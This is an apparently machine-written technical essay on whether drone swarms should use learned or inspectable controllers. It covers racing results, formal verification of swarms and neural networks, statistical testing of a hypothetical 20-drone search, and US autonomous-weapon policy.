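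The Delft drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament, but none of the three finished their race against it, and neither drone finished the final. Its semi-final time of 16.59 seconds was about 13% faster than the best human time in the knockout races. Two other autonomous teams did not finish their quarter-finals against human pilots.

The Delft team trained several networks, and the faster ones were generally less reliable. The one that won the solo time trial completed five of its seven flights (71%), while the most cautious completed 38 of 43 (88%). The simulator closely matched real lap times but not real crash rates, which a safety assessor would need far more. The crash rates were off because the simulator left out errors in the drone's estimate of its own position.

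### How close a well-tuned planner comes

In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues reported that no traditional method had achieved lap times competitive with Swift or human champions. Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025) achieved competitive times in *On Your Own* with trajectory tracking and MPC, which they tuned much more thoroughly than the planners in the earlier comparisons. A second filter smoothed the drone's position estimate, which allowed more aggressive control, and a predictor compensated for the delay between measurement and motor response. They credit these improvements with an advantage of about two seconds on tracks where a good lap takes four to six.

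On the first track, using only onboard sensors, their drone averaged 4.65 seconds a lap over six laps. The world champion Minchan Kim averaged 4.71 seconds over 196 laps, although his best lap of 3.84 seconds was much faster than the drone's best of 4.40. On a second track without motion capture, Kim was faster, averaging 5.80 seconds against the drone's 6.02. The drone's lap times varied much less than his. It crashed four times on that track, three of them in collisions with Kim's drone.

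The planner still gave up some speed to be predictable. Bosello and colleagues limited its planned thrust to 3.8 times the drone's weight, although the drone could produce about seven times its weight, because plans that used more thrust failed in a hairpin turn. The second track was nearly the same as Swift's, so the lap times can be roughly compared. Swift's best lap was 5.11 seconds, on a drone with less thrust for its weight. Bosello and colleagues report their own best lap as 5.60 seconds in one table and 5.92 in another.

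Even this planner was not fully inspectable. The system used two neural networks, with 3.2 million and 1.1 million parameters, to find the gates in camera images, and it relied on those detections to correct its position. A strict ban on opaque components would therefore exclude the strongest conventional racer along with the learned ones. Any proposal to restrict swarms to inspectable controllers has to specify whether learned vision is allowed.

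Learning can also combine vision and control in a single network. Bahnam and colleagues had to reward their controller for keeping the gates in view, because nothing else in its training encouraged this. *SkyDreamer* (2025) describes a network that turns rough outlines of the gates from the camera into motor commands without first estimating a position. The network flew a real drone through manoeuvres such as an inverted loop. Removing human-designed steps could improve performance, but the evidence for champion-level speed still comes mainly from systems that keep vision and control separate.

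Cameras may bring swarms a different benefit by lowering their cost and extending their endurance. Díez and Aznar (2026), in *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design*, trained small networks to steer ground robots from a single camera each. In tests run only in simulation, the robots explored buildings about as well as robots using traditional methods with more expensive distance sensors, and used 31.4% less energy on average.

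### Coordination that nobody wrote down

Controllers built for solo racing ignore other aircraft. In the Abu Dhabi race for four autonomous drones, the Delft drone could not detect the others, flew into one of them and came third. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks for races with several drones. In their "league" method, a network races against its own earlier versions and against other learned controllers that race differently. Without being programmed to do so, it learned to block opponents, hold back when overtaking was unsafe, and allow for the downwash from nearby drones.

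Four copies of the network raced each other on real drones and covered 91% of the race distance on average before finishing or crashing. The network also finished all five of its one-on-one races against the Swiss champion Marvin Schaepper, who covered 53% of the distance on average. Much of the difference came from Schaepper taking risks to catch up.

Other comparisons, all in simulation, are more relevant to swarms because they show what happens when several drones run the same controller. Drones trained to race alone all chose the same line, and when four raced together, they collided at the first gate 85% of the time. Four networks trained together avoided each other almost perfectly by settling on different lines. But when every drone in a race ran a copy of just one of those networks, the drones covered only about 60% of the distance, because the coordination had depended on those particular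 partners. League training raised the distance covered to about 90%, with laps only 0.03 seconds slower than those of the drones trained alone. With eight drones, twice the number in training, the distance covered fell to 56%.

In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) rewarded two networks mainly for passing gates and finishing laps ahead of each other. The networks learned to fly fast, overtake and block without being rewarded directly for doing so. They transferred more reliably to real 32-gram drones than networks rewarded for progress along the track. Their inputs did not include the obstacles, so they had to learn each obstacle's position during training, which makes the skill specific to one layout.

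Both studies compared learned controllers with other learned controllers. Pasumarti and colleagues tuned theirs carefully but did not include a planner, so the results do not measure how much performance is lost by using an inspectable controller. They argue that planners which model opponents become too slow as the environment grows more complex. The racers received one another's positions from motion capture and competed rather than pursuing a common goal. The results are evidence that learning can produce close-range coordination, but they are not evidence that a field swarm would achieve it.

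### Flying through clutter

The strongest conventional swarm flights took place outdoors. In *Swarm of micro flying robots in the wild* (2022), researchers at Zhejiang University flew ten palm-sized drones through a dense bamboo forest. Each drone used its own sensors and computer and shared its planned trajectory with the others by radio. Each drone's planner took a few milliseconds to find a path that balanced flight time, clearance from obstacles and distance from the other drones. The planner was not a trained network, and a reviewer can read the criteria it used.

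That software, Ego-PlannerV2, became a standard opponent for learned controllers. *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a learned controller flew more stably than the planner and reached a higher top speed. The tests comprised ten real flights at each of three target speeds, up to 7 metres per second, in each of four cluttered indoor spaces. Although trained only among stationary obstacles, the network avoided an obstacle moving at 0.5 metres per second in all ten real tests, but it succeeded in only 64% of 100 simulated trials with dense moving obstacles. The comparison covers one drone, not ten. The size of the advantage also depends on how cautiously the planner was set, since a planner set to keep its distance from obstacles flies slowly.

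*Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026) describes a fairer way to make such a comparison. The researchers trained drones to follow a leader using laser range sensors, without radio messages. They gave every competing method the same sensor data and tuned each one until it flocked about equally well in open space, then tested them all among obstacles. Such a learned flock could be valuable where an enemy jams the radio, because the planner in the bamboo forest relied on drones sharing their trajectories.

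*LEARN* (2025) used a learned controller to fly six tiny quadrotors around cylindrical obstacles, both indoors and outdoors. A simple planner drew each drone's path, and the controller followed it while steering round obstacles and neighbours. A single drone could reliably pass through a 20-centimetre gap, about twice its own width. Together with the 16 quadrotors that Zhou and colleagues flew, these results show that learned flight works on real groups, but not that it clearly outperforms the best planners on the same task. No advantage as large as the one in racing has yet appeared.

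### Learning inside a readable structure

Some designers let a network choose among behaviours that a person wrote. Kannapiran, Oikonomou and colleagues (2025) tried this, in simulation only, in *Ant-inspired Walling Strategies for Scalable Swarm Separation*. Two groups of 30 robots had to spread out without mixing. In the hand-written three-state machine, a robot wandered at random until it met a member of the other group, stopped for a while to form part of a wall, and then moved away. In the learned version, a network chose among four similar behaviours, using the distance, direction and group of the seven nearest robots.

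In one scenario, where the robots started at random positions, the network reduced mixing by 40–50% compared with the state machine during the first 300 steps. However, the state machine was a weak baseline, because the researchers ran it with a stopping time of either zero or three seconds, while the network had 500,000 training steps. A search like Chocolate's over the state machine's thresholds might have closed some of the gap.

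The hybrid keeps only part of the interpretability that Kannapiran and colleagues say it retains from finite-state logic. A reviewer still knows what a robot does in each state, and a separate collision-avoidance routine remains outside the network's control. A reviewer of the original machine could also read the conditions for changing state, but in the hybrid these are inside the network and can't be read. In the search for the vehicle, the reviewer would know that the drones could turn back from the hospital, but not under what conditions.

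The learning can also take place outside the controller. Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors*, gave each robot a sensor that detects only whether another robot is ahead. The controller consists of four numbers, a forward speed and a turning rate for each of the two readings. A neural network learned to compare videos of simulated swarms, and an evolutionary search looked for controllers whose behaviour differed from any already found. Eight real robots then gathered, circled or dispersed using controllers from the search.

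Mattson and colleagues made the simulated robots less capable than the real ones so that the search could not exploit abilities the real robots lacked. Behaviours found in an uncalibrated simulator were much less likely to work on the real robots. The finished controller is completely readable, but its simplicity limits what the swarm can achieve.

### Where to expect a large gain

Learned controllers have the clearest advantage when a vehicle operates near its physical limits, where small model errors matter and a planner has to give up thrust to stay reliable. A learned racing controller was about 8–13% faster than planners slowed enough to fly reliably, and on the most powerful drone the planners did not work at all. The gap shrinks when the planner is well tuned and the mission does not need maximum speed.

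Learning may also help when vehicles must react to one another at close range or cannot share their plans, but published comparisons rarely include a strong planner. Racing also suits learning because it has a simple score and a track that can be simulated accurately. Slow robots with crude sensors, such as the e-pucks, gain little from faster reactions, and a few well-chosen behaviours may be enough to solve the task.

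A learned controller would gain little in the search for the missing vehicle. Each of the 20 drones has to search a square about 450 metres on a side. If its camera covers a strip 50 metres wide, it needs nine passes and eight turns. At 10 metres per second, the passes take a little under seven minutes. Saving a full second on every turn would shorten the search by about 2%, so premise E2 would fail even if E1 held.

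In interception, by contrast, an 8% difference in speed could decide the mission, because a drone that has to catch an agile aircraft may fail completely if it is slightly slower through the turns. Bahnam and colleagues expect fast autonomous flight to have both offensive and defensive military uses.

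## What can be proved about a swarm's behaviour

Premise R3 holds that developers can show that inspectable controllers stay within bounds, and R2 holds that they cannot do the same for opaque ones at a bearable cost. Formal verification offers the strongest evidence that a controller stays within bounds. It proves that a model of a system meets a requirement in every case the model allows, whereas a test covers only the cases tried. *On formal specification of emergent behaviours in swarm robotic systems* (Winfield, Sa and colleagues, 2005) was probably the first paper to specify a swarm's emergent behaviour in formal logic.

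### Searching every state

Suppose that each of the 20 search drones runs a finite-state machine with four states.

| State | What the drone is doing | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Flying the search pattern | Margin, Landed |
| Margin | Turning back, within 50 metres of the forbidden zone | Search, Inside |
| Inside | Leaving the zone after a gust or a position error | Landed |
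| Landed | Nothing further | None |

The requirement is that no more than two drones are ever inside the zone at the same moment. Temporal logic adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, and in that notation the requirement becomes "always, Inside ≤ 2". A model checker tests it by exhaustive search:

1. Put the starting state of the whole swarm, with all 20 drones in Search, on a list.
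2. Take a state off the list and check the requirement there.
3. Work out every state that one move by one drone can lead to, and add any that have not come up before.
4. Repeat until a check fails or the list is empty.

An empty list amounts to a proof, because every state that the model can reach has passed. If a state fails, the checker returns the moves that led to it, known as a counterexample. Here it would find a six-move counterexample, in which three drones fly into the margin and gusts then push all three into the zone. An engineer might add a rule that a drone may enter the margin only if its radio reports fewer than two others in the margin or the zone. With this rule, the search ends without a violation.

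That proof depends on the drones moving one at a time in step 3. If three real drones check their radios at the same instant, each detects that the margin is empty, and all three fly in. The proof is correct for its own model, but a model that allows simultaneous moves would represent the drones more accurately and expose the fault.

### Counting drones instead of naming them

If each of 20 drones can be in one of four states, the swarm has 4<sup>20</sup> joint states, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that checked a million a second would need about 13 days to check them all, and more than 36,000 years for 30 drones. Schupp, Leofante and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems*, note that earlier researchers who modelled each robot's controller in realistic detail could check only swarms of fewer than four robots.

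Counter abstraction shrinks the problem by recording only how many drones are in each state. The number of ways to divide 20 drones among four states is

C(23, 3) = (23 × 22 × 21) / 6 = 1,771.

The radio rule makes most of these unreachable, so the checker visits only 118. For 30 drones, the total rises only to 5,456.

The shortcut loses no relevant information if all the drones run the same controller, if a drone's options depend on how many others are in each state and not on which ones, and if the requirement is only about numbers of drones. The search drones don't quite meet these conditions because their radios have a short range, so a drone north of the hospital may not hear two others in the margin to the south. A result proved on a model in which every drone hears every other would then be false for the real swarm.

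Counting also discards each drone's identity and position. Engineers can't use the counts to check whether a particular drone with a failing battery gets home, or whether eight drones will reach the narrow gap between the hospital and the edge of the search area at the same time. They could restore positions by dividing the area into 400 squares, 100 metres on a side, but each drone would then have 1,600 possible conditions instead of four, and even the number of possible counts would exceed 10<sup>45</sup>.

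### Proofs for a swarm of any size

A proof for 20 drones does not cover the 19 that remain if one breaks down. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, give the example of ten flying robots that hold a formation until an eleventh joins and breaks it. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a property holds for all swarm sizes, so Kouvaros and Lomuscio ask the narrower question of whether it always holds from some threshold size upward, which an algorithm can always decide.

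Their method applies to identical robots with finitely many states that move in step on a finite grid.

1. They build one abstract model that follows a few robots exactly. For the rest, it records only which states are occupied, not how many robots occupy them, so the same finite model stands for swarms of every larger size.
2. They unfold the model into a tree of possible histories. They cut off a loop once further repetitions could no longer affect whether the property holds.
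3. They count how many robots it would take to produce every history in the tree. This number is the threshold. Either all swarms of at least that size have the property, or none of them do.
4. They check one swarm of exactly that size with an ordinary model checker, and the answer carries over to every larger swarm.

They applied this to a simplified version of Beta, an algorithm meant to gather robots into a cluster. The robots moved on a five-by-five grid whose opposite edges join, and each could detect others in its own cell and the eight around it. A robot that loses contact with a neighbour turns round if too few of its remaining neighbours can still detect the lost one. Otherwise, it makes a random 90-degree turn if it has gained neighbours, and moves forward one cell if it hasn't. The property was that each robot's own state guarantees that it will eventually become and stay connected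 to all the others, directly or through other robots.

The threshold was 16, and the check on 16 robots failed, so no swarm of 16 or more robots following these rules is guaranteed to settle into a lasting cluster. Simulation could not have established this for every swarm size. However, Kouvaros and Lomuscio had set the limit for "too few" neighbours at zero. As they describe the rule, a robot with that limit never turns round to recover a lost neighbour, so the failure is not very surprising.

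The method is somewhat easier to apply to inspectable controllers. A state machine already has the finite list of states that the method needs, whereas an engineer would first have to approximate a neural network that takes continuous inputs. But a reviewer would have needed this calculation to learn that Beta's rules do not work, even though they are short and readable.

### Robots with clocks

Grids and counts leave out physical quantities that change continuously. A hybrid automaton includes them by combining a finite-state machine with equations for quantities such as position, speed or time. The usual analysis computes a region that is certain to contain every state the system can reach. The system is safe if this region contains no forbidden state. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the region may also contain states the system cannot reach.

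Schupp and colleagues used this approach on robots that come to flash their lamps in unison. Each robot has a clock that runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the robot flashes and resets its clock to 0. Whenever one robot flashes, each of the others multiplies its own clock by a fixed factor slightly above 1, or resets it if the result would be 1 or more. The clocks fall into step, although the rule contains no explicit instruction to synchronise.

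Schupp and colleagues modelled the same behaviour in four ways that are equivalent in theory, and measured the size of each model and the time needed to analyse it up to a fixed number of steps.

| How the model represents a flash | Transitions with eight robots | Analysis time with six robots |
|---|---|---|
| A separate signal for each robot | 58,728 | 64.6 s |
| Separate signals, with all robots finishing their adjustment together | 1,032 | 3.0 s |
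| One shared flag | 13,122 | 9.9 s |
| One shared flag, with two of the states merged | 6,817 | 16.9 s |

Only the second model handled seven robots in the time allowed, and none handled eight. The choice of model did not change the result, only whether the analysis finished in time. Developing the more efficient second model took care, and Schupp and colleagues say that such simplifications are hard to automate.

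They then improved the analysis, mainly by treating the robots separately where possible and skipping combinations of moves that could not occur. This let them prove, in just under four minutes, that 280 robots would synchronise. However, each clock's starting value was known exactly and the rule involves no chance, so the proof covers essentially a single run. When they allowed the starting values to vary by a hundredth of a flashing cycle, the analysis succeeded for two robots but not for three within its one-minute limit.

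This result counts against R3 more than any other in this part of the literature. The controller is about as readable as a controller can be, and the robots don't move. The obstacle was the number of ways three clocks can interact, which is a property of the group.

### Checking a neural network

To verify a network, the engineer also begins by stating the requirement as bounds, specifying a range for each input and the outputs that would be unacceptable for any input in those ranges. In most verified networks, each unit either passes on its input, if that is positive, or outputs zero.

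Take a network that corrects a drone's course. Its input *x* is the drone's sideways deviation, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and two units compute

a = max(0, *x*) and b = max(0, −*x*).

The output, y = a + b, is the strength of the correction, and the requirement is that y never exceeds 1. The check then goes as follows:

1. Bound each unit separately. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This is too loose to settle the matter, because it ignores the fact that a and b are never positive together.
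2. Split on the sign of a unit's input. If *x* is positive or zero, then a = *x* and b = 0, so y = *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is negative, then a = 0 and b = −*x*, so y = −*x*, which is again at most 1.
3. Since both cases meet the requirement, it holds for every permitted input.

In a larger network, some cases remain unsettled after one split. The tool then either finds an input that violates the requirement or splits on another unit. Each split doubles the number of cases, so a network with *n* undecided units may need 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> for 300 units. Good bounds usually settle many units at once, as a single split settled both units here, but no known method is fast in every case. One set of test problems translates hard logic puzzles into small networks, so any tool that verified every network quickly would also solve the puzzles quickly.

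The standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, and five outputs score the possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. A typical requirement is that, whenever another aircraft is close ahead and approaching, the advisory "no turn needed" does not have the lowest score. Engineers check four of the ten requirements on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks.

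Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the original checks took from seconds to days and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each check so that the whole set would fit within six hours. Under that limit, checking a network of this size no longer takes prohibitively long, which weakens R2 for requirements of this kind.

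The competition's networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but the size a tool can handle depends heavily on what it has to prove. The largest network classifies images, and the tools had to show that changes to some pixels in a given picture would not alter the label. The easiest of these tasks involved a single pixel. A controller requirement often has to hold across all the conditions in which the vehicle may operate, and the networks in the control tasks were much smaller. One set of tasks contained safety checks for nine control problems, with networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Another, with 275 network parameters, concerned the stability of a simplified quadrotor that moves in two dimensions.

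The Delft team's racing network has fewer units than an ACAS Xu network, so its size alone would not rule out this kind of check. EvoStick's 50-weight networks have no hidden units to split on. A network that steers directly from camera images is harder to check, because even a small image gives it thousands of inputs.

Verification tools also make mistakes. Three of the seven in the competition gave wrong answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample on the main set of problems. Kaulen and colleagues also found that rounding differences between computers could make a counterexample work on one machine and fail on another. The winning tool gave no wrong answers and settled 2,575 checks, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. In the longer term, Kaulen and colleagues want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

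### From one decision to a whole flight

Each ACAS Xu check concerns one advisory for one set of readings. It does not prove that two aircraft following the advisories for a minute will stay apart. Whether they do depends on how the aircraft respond to each command, what their sensors then measure, and what the network outputs next. In a swarm, each drone's next readings also depend on what all the others have just done.

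In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) verified such loops for networks with memory, which base their actions on past as well as current readings. In one test, 64 units with memory controlled a single simulated lunar lander. Determining whether it would stay within a given tilt after ten steps took seven to nine minutes. The oldest method in their comparison exceeded its 10,000-second limit at step six.

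In their multi-agent test, Hosseini and colleagues used two or four agents that had to spread out over a set of landmarks without colliding. Each agent had a network with two layers of eight units and could start anywhere in the area. They checked up to nine steps, and the time needed grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. The requirements covered only the first agent, for example whether it reached a landmark and stayed there, and did not include collisions.

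At ten decisions a second, nine steps cover less than a second of flight, whereas each drone makes about 4,200 decisions in a seven-minute search. The Delft network sends 500 commands a second, so nine steps take 18 milliseconds.

A proof can sometimes avoid working step by step by using an inductive invariant, a set of states that includes every starting state and that the system can never leave. If every state in the set is acceptable, the requirement always holds. Hosseini and colleagues used this technique to prove that one 32-unit network would keep a simulated pole balanced on a cart indefinitely. Such sets are hard to find, and Hosseini and colleagues show that no algorithm can settle every requirement of unlimited duration.

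Other researchers estimate how often a requirement fails instead of proving that it never does. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ask what share of the possible memories of a network with memory would lead to an undesired action for a given observation. They show that computing the exact share is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true. They therefore train a classifier to recognise memories that could really arise, sample from those, and report an estimate with an error bound.

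The extension to several agents checks each agent separately and reports the worst result. That keeps the work manageable, but the worst agent's result doesn't determine how likely a failure is somewhere in the swarm. If the worst of 20 drones fails in 1% of cases, the chance that at least one fails could be anywhere between 1% and 20%. The definition also leaves out failures that can't be attributed to any single agent. In the gap beside the hospital, each of the eight drones follows its rules in the right order of priority, but they still end up too close together.

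Another approach is to train a readable substitute for the network and verify that, as *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) does with decision trees. A proof about a tree applies to the original network only where the two agree. The same difficulty arises when a network replaces an exact formula. *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2026) proves that a safety condition protects an aircraft against a pursuer that behaves in an assumed way. However, the deployed controller uses a neural estimate of that condition, and because the estimate can err in either direction, the guarantee does not carry over. Training the network to err only on the cautious side would restore the guarantee but somewhat reduce performance.

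Learned controllers can currently handle larger groups than verification methods can. The multi-aircraft application in *GURU* (2026), a system that combines learned controllers with symbolic checks, improved mission success in simulation, but the share of simulated scenarios with a collision rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. The local controller weighed separation between aircraft against other objectives, and no independent check enforced it. As the next step, *GURU* proposes making separation a hard constraint with its own independent check, which a runtime monitor could perform in flight.

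### Comparing the model with real robots

Every proof described so far is about a model, so the model must also be checked against the real swarm. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) do this with what they call a corroborative approach. They examined the same swarm with a formal model, a simple simulator, a detailed physics simulator and real robots, and compared the results. Their case is the cloakroom from *AERoS*, reduced to five robots and three carriers in an arena 3.7 metres square.

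One requirement protects a fire exit by forbidding any robot to enter a red zone in front of it and allowing no more than one to enter an amber buffer around that zone. Another is the 10% limit on idle robots, meaning those that have not moved for more than ten seconds. In a swarm of five, one idle robot is already 20% of the swarm, so no robot may stand still for more than ten seconds.

The formal model has six states: searching, picking up, dropping off, and a collision-avoidance state for each. It uses counter abstraction, so it tracks the number of robots in each state. Abeywickrama and colleagues took its probabilities from the simulators instead of assuming them. They ran the simple simulator 1,000 times and the detailed one ten times, with each run lasting 200 simulated seconds. They averaged the runs and sorted the results into five levels, then used PRISM, a model checker that computes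 probabilities, to test about 55 properties.

The model checker found that the swarm violated the fire-exit requirement and produced a counterexample in which a robot was in the red zone by the eleventh time step. Five trials with real robots confirmed the violation. The table gives the average time, out of 200 seconds, that the robots spent in each situation.

| Situation | Detailed simulator | Real robots |
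|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

All the methods showed that the swarm broke the rule, but the detailed simulator underestimated the extent of the violation by a factor of up to four. A developer using the simulator would have correctly decided whether to redesign the robots, but would have seriously underestimated how often the exit would be blocked. There were few trials, and the tracking cameras sometimes lost sight of a robot, once for almost 23 seconds.

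This violation was easy to find because the robots wandered at random and nothing in their controllers made them avoid the exit, whose red zone covers about 11% of the floor. A swarm that appears to meet its requirements would be a harder test, because the methods might then disagree. The four kinds of evidence are also not fully independent. The formal model's probabilities come from the simulators, so errors in the simulators carry over to the model, and only the real robots could have revealed a fault that the simulators share.

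The exercise did improve the design. Verification engineers noticed that the simulated robots jumped straight from picking up a carrier to searching for the next, and the designers added an explicit drop-off state. The model also showed that the robots spent more time avoiding collisions than working, so they could get in one another's way indefinitely. Abeywickrama and colleagues plan to add random time limits to the avoidance states. With an inspectable controller, a reviewer can trace such findings to a named state and change it, but this helps developers repair a swarm more than it helps them prove it safe.

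### Requirements that each drone can meet alone

Some requirements avoid the difficulties of scale because they apply to each drone separately, whatever its neighbours do. "No drone enters the hospital's airspace" can be such a requirement. In the hand-written rules for the search, turning back from that airspace has priority over keeping clear of other drones, so a neighbour cannot push a drone across the boundary by coming too close. If engineers prove that one drone stops in time whatever the others do, the proof covers 20 drones or 200, provided that none collide.

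The argument needs only a little physics. Suppose that a drone flies at 10 metres per second, reacts within half a second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and has a position error of at most 5 metres. The distance it needs is

5 + 10²/(2 × 2) + 5 = 35 metres,

which is less than the 50 metres at which the rule takes effect.

A drone cannot guarantee that it will stay 30 metres from the others without knowing how they will move. Finding the vehicle within ten minutes depends on the whole swarm, the terrain and luck. R3 therefore holds for some requirements and fails for others, even with the same readable controller. Whether a requirement can be proved depends mostly on whether it splits into separate requirements on single drones, and a designer can arrange for that by giving the right rule priority.

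A learned controller could in principle satisfy the same requirement about the zone. But braking from 10 metres per second takes five seconds, or 50 decisions at ten per second. Engineers would have to show that the network keeps braking through all 50, or find an invariant that covers them together. They can avoid this by moving the rule into a separate program that overrides the network. Then they need to verify only that program and the braking it commands.

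In either case, the proof holds only under its assumptions. If a tailwind carries the drone at 15 metres per second over the ground, the same calculation gives about 69 metres, and the drone enters the hospital's airspace. The proof would still be valid for a drone that never exceeds 10 metres per second, so engineers would have to measure how fast the drones fly in the winds they are likely to meet.

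## Testing a swarm and the rules for fielding it

Developers have to fly a swarm and count what goes wrong, because many requirements on it have no proof and every proof rests on assumptions that somebody has to check. The effort needed to gather the evidence required under premise R1 depends partly on arithmetic, which is the same for every controller, and partly on what the authorities ask for.

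### Counting clean trials

Suppose that a search fails if any drone enters the hospital's airspace or if two drones collide, and let *p* be the chance of failure in one search. If the searches are independent, the chance of *n* clean ones in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Testers who have seen *n* clean searches then ask how high *p* could still be. By convention, they rule out any value that would have given such a record less than a 5% chance, so the highest value left is the one for which

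(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

For small *p*, this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3% after 100 searches without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean searches needed | Working days at ten searches a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 3 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 30 |
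| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,996 |

To show a failure rate below 1 in 100, testers need 473 searches if one fails and 628 if two fail. They also have to fix the number of searches in advance, because a team that keeps flying until the figures look good will pass too many bad swarms. Even a good swarm that fails once in 1,000 searches, a tenth of the limit, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 searches.

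A few trials can expose a frequent fault but cannot rule out a rare one. Abeywickrama and colleagues needed only five trials to confirm that their cloakroom robots blocked the fire exit. Five trials without a failure would have shown only that the failure rate was probably below 45%. Song and colleagues' network flew their most powerful drone for 15 laps without a failure, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%, even if every lap counts as an independent trial.

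### One search, one trial

Twenty drones that search together count as one trial. They react to one another, fly in the same wind and run the same software, so a fault that traps one drone will often trap several. Fifteen clean searches therefore put an upper bound of 18% on the rate of group failures, such as the crowding in the narrow gap beside the hospital. The 300 drone flights in those searches would show a rate below 1 in 100 only if they were independent.

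For a requirement that applies to each drone separately, the useful number lies somewhere between 15 and 300. Statisticians approximate it as

effective trials = *mk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of searches, *k* is the number of drones in each, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two drones in the same search. If the drones fail independently, ρ is 0 and all 300 flights count. If they always fail together, ρ is 1 and only the 15 searches count. A correlation of just 0.1 cuts the 300 flights to about 103, for a bound of roughly 3%. Unfortunately, a clean record gives testers no way to estimate ρ, because they cannot see how failures cluster until there have been some.

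Testers also have to treat swarm size as a separate test condition. The simulated racing drones that Geles and colleagues trained in groups of four did much worse in groups of eight, so results from 20 search drones are weak evidence of how the 12 that remain after losses will perform.

### Conditions that the trials leave out

The bound holds only for conditions like those of the trials. If testers draw the conditions at random from those the swarm will meet in service, the bound applies to the average failure rate over that mix. Suppose that one combination of wind and failed radios occurs in 1 search in 200, always causes a failure, and is the only cause of failure. The overall failure rate is then 0.5%, which is below 1 in 100, and there is a 22% chance that the combination never occurs in 299 searches. A rescue service might accept this, since the weather doesn't depend on the swarm's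 weaknesses. But an enemy who discovers the combination can make the swarm fail whenever the wind is right by jamming its radios.

Testers cannot try every condition either. With ten factors, such as wind, light, terrain and the state of the radios, and ten settings for each, there are ten billion combinations. Combinatorial testing covers every pair of settings instead of every full combination, which takes only 121 well-chosen searches in this case. This finds faults that one or two settings trigger, but since it tries each pair only about once, it cannot establish how often the swarm fails. The variable that causes trouble may also be one that testers cannot set directly, such as the number of drones that reach the gap together, which depends on everything that happened earlier in the search.

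### What an update does to the count

Each clean trial is evidence only about the version of the controller that flew, so a changed controller starts with no trials. A team that updates its software every week and flies ten searches each working day gets at most 50 trials of any version. Even if all 50 are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 6%, however many years the programme lasts.

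After a controller is changed, earlier trials remain useful evidence about a failure if engineers can show that the change cannot affect that failure. If an engineer edits the hand-written rules to change how widely a drone circles a possible vehicle, a reviewer can confirm that the higher-priority rule for turning back from the hospital is unchanged, keep the evidence about the airspace and repeat the other tests. Retraining a network may change every weight, so a reviewer cannot identify a part that stayed the same. The Delft team's racing networks differed in reliability, so one network's record is a poor guide to another's.

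This argument holds better for evidence about single drones than for evidence about the group. A drone that circles more widely reaches its next search strip later, and so do the drones that make way for it. Changing one number can therefore alter how many drones meet at the gap several minutes later, and testers have to check for this even when the code is readable.

### When readable structure saves tests

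A reviewer who has read a controller, proved part of it correct and watched similar ones succeed already knows something about how reliable it is. Bayesian statistics can express that knowledge as a number of failure-free trials. If it is equivalent to 200 trials, the testers need about 100 actual searches instead of 299 to show a failure rate below 1 in 100. The figure of 200 is hard to defend to someone who doubts it, though a readable controller sometimes helps.

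Fewer tests may be enough for a requirement that engineers have already proved on stated assumptions. In the calculation for the hospital's airspace, a drone needs 35 metres to stop and has 50. Testers can measure speed, reaction time, braking and position error on every flight, which shows them how much of the margin is left and not just whether the drone passed. Thirty measured stops may then be better evidence than 300 clean searches. Reviewers can extrapolate from those stops because they know that the rule commands full braking every time. With a network, testers could measure the same stopping distances, but they would have no such reason to expect the next stop to resemble the last.

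Testers also need not vary a condition if they can show that the controller ignores it. The turn-back rule uses only the drone's position and the stored outline of the zone, so its tests need not be repeated by day and by night. By contrast, if a network receives every sensor reading at once, any of them may affect the turn.

A controller's structure can also make simulated trials more useful. Ligot and Birattari's simulator was far more accurate for modular e-puck controllers than for evolved networks. This supports giving some weight to simulated runs of the modular controllers and hardly any to those of the networks, although the comparison covered scores, not rare failures. Neither kind of controller much reduces the testing needed for requirements that depend on the whole group, such as finding the vehicle within ten minutes.

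### The directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, however autonomous, so the 20 search drones would not need its approvals. They would need them if they carried weapons and could select and attack the vehicle on their own.

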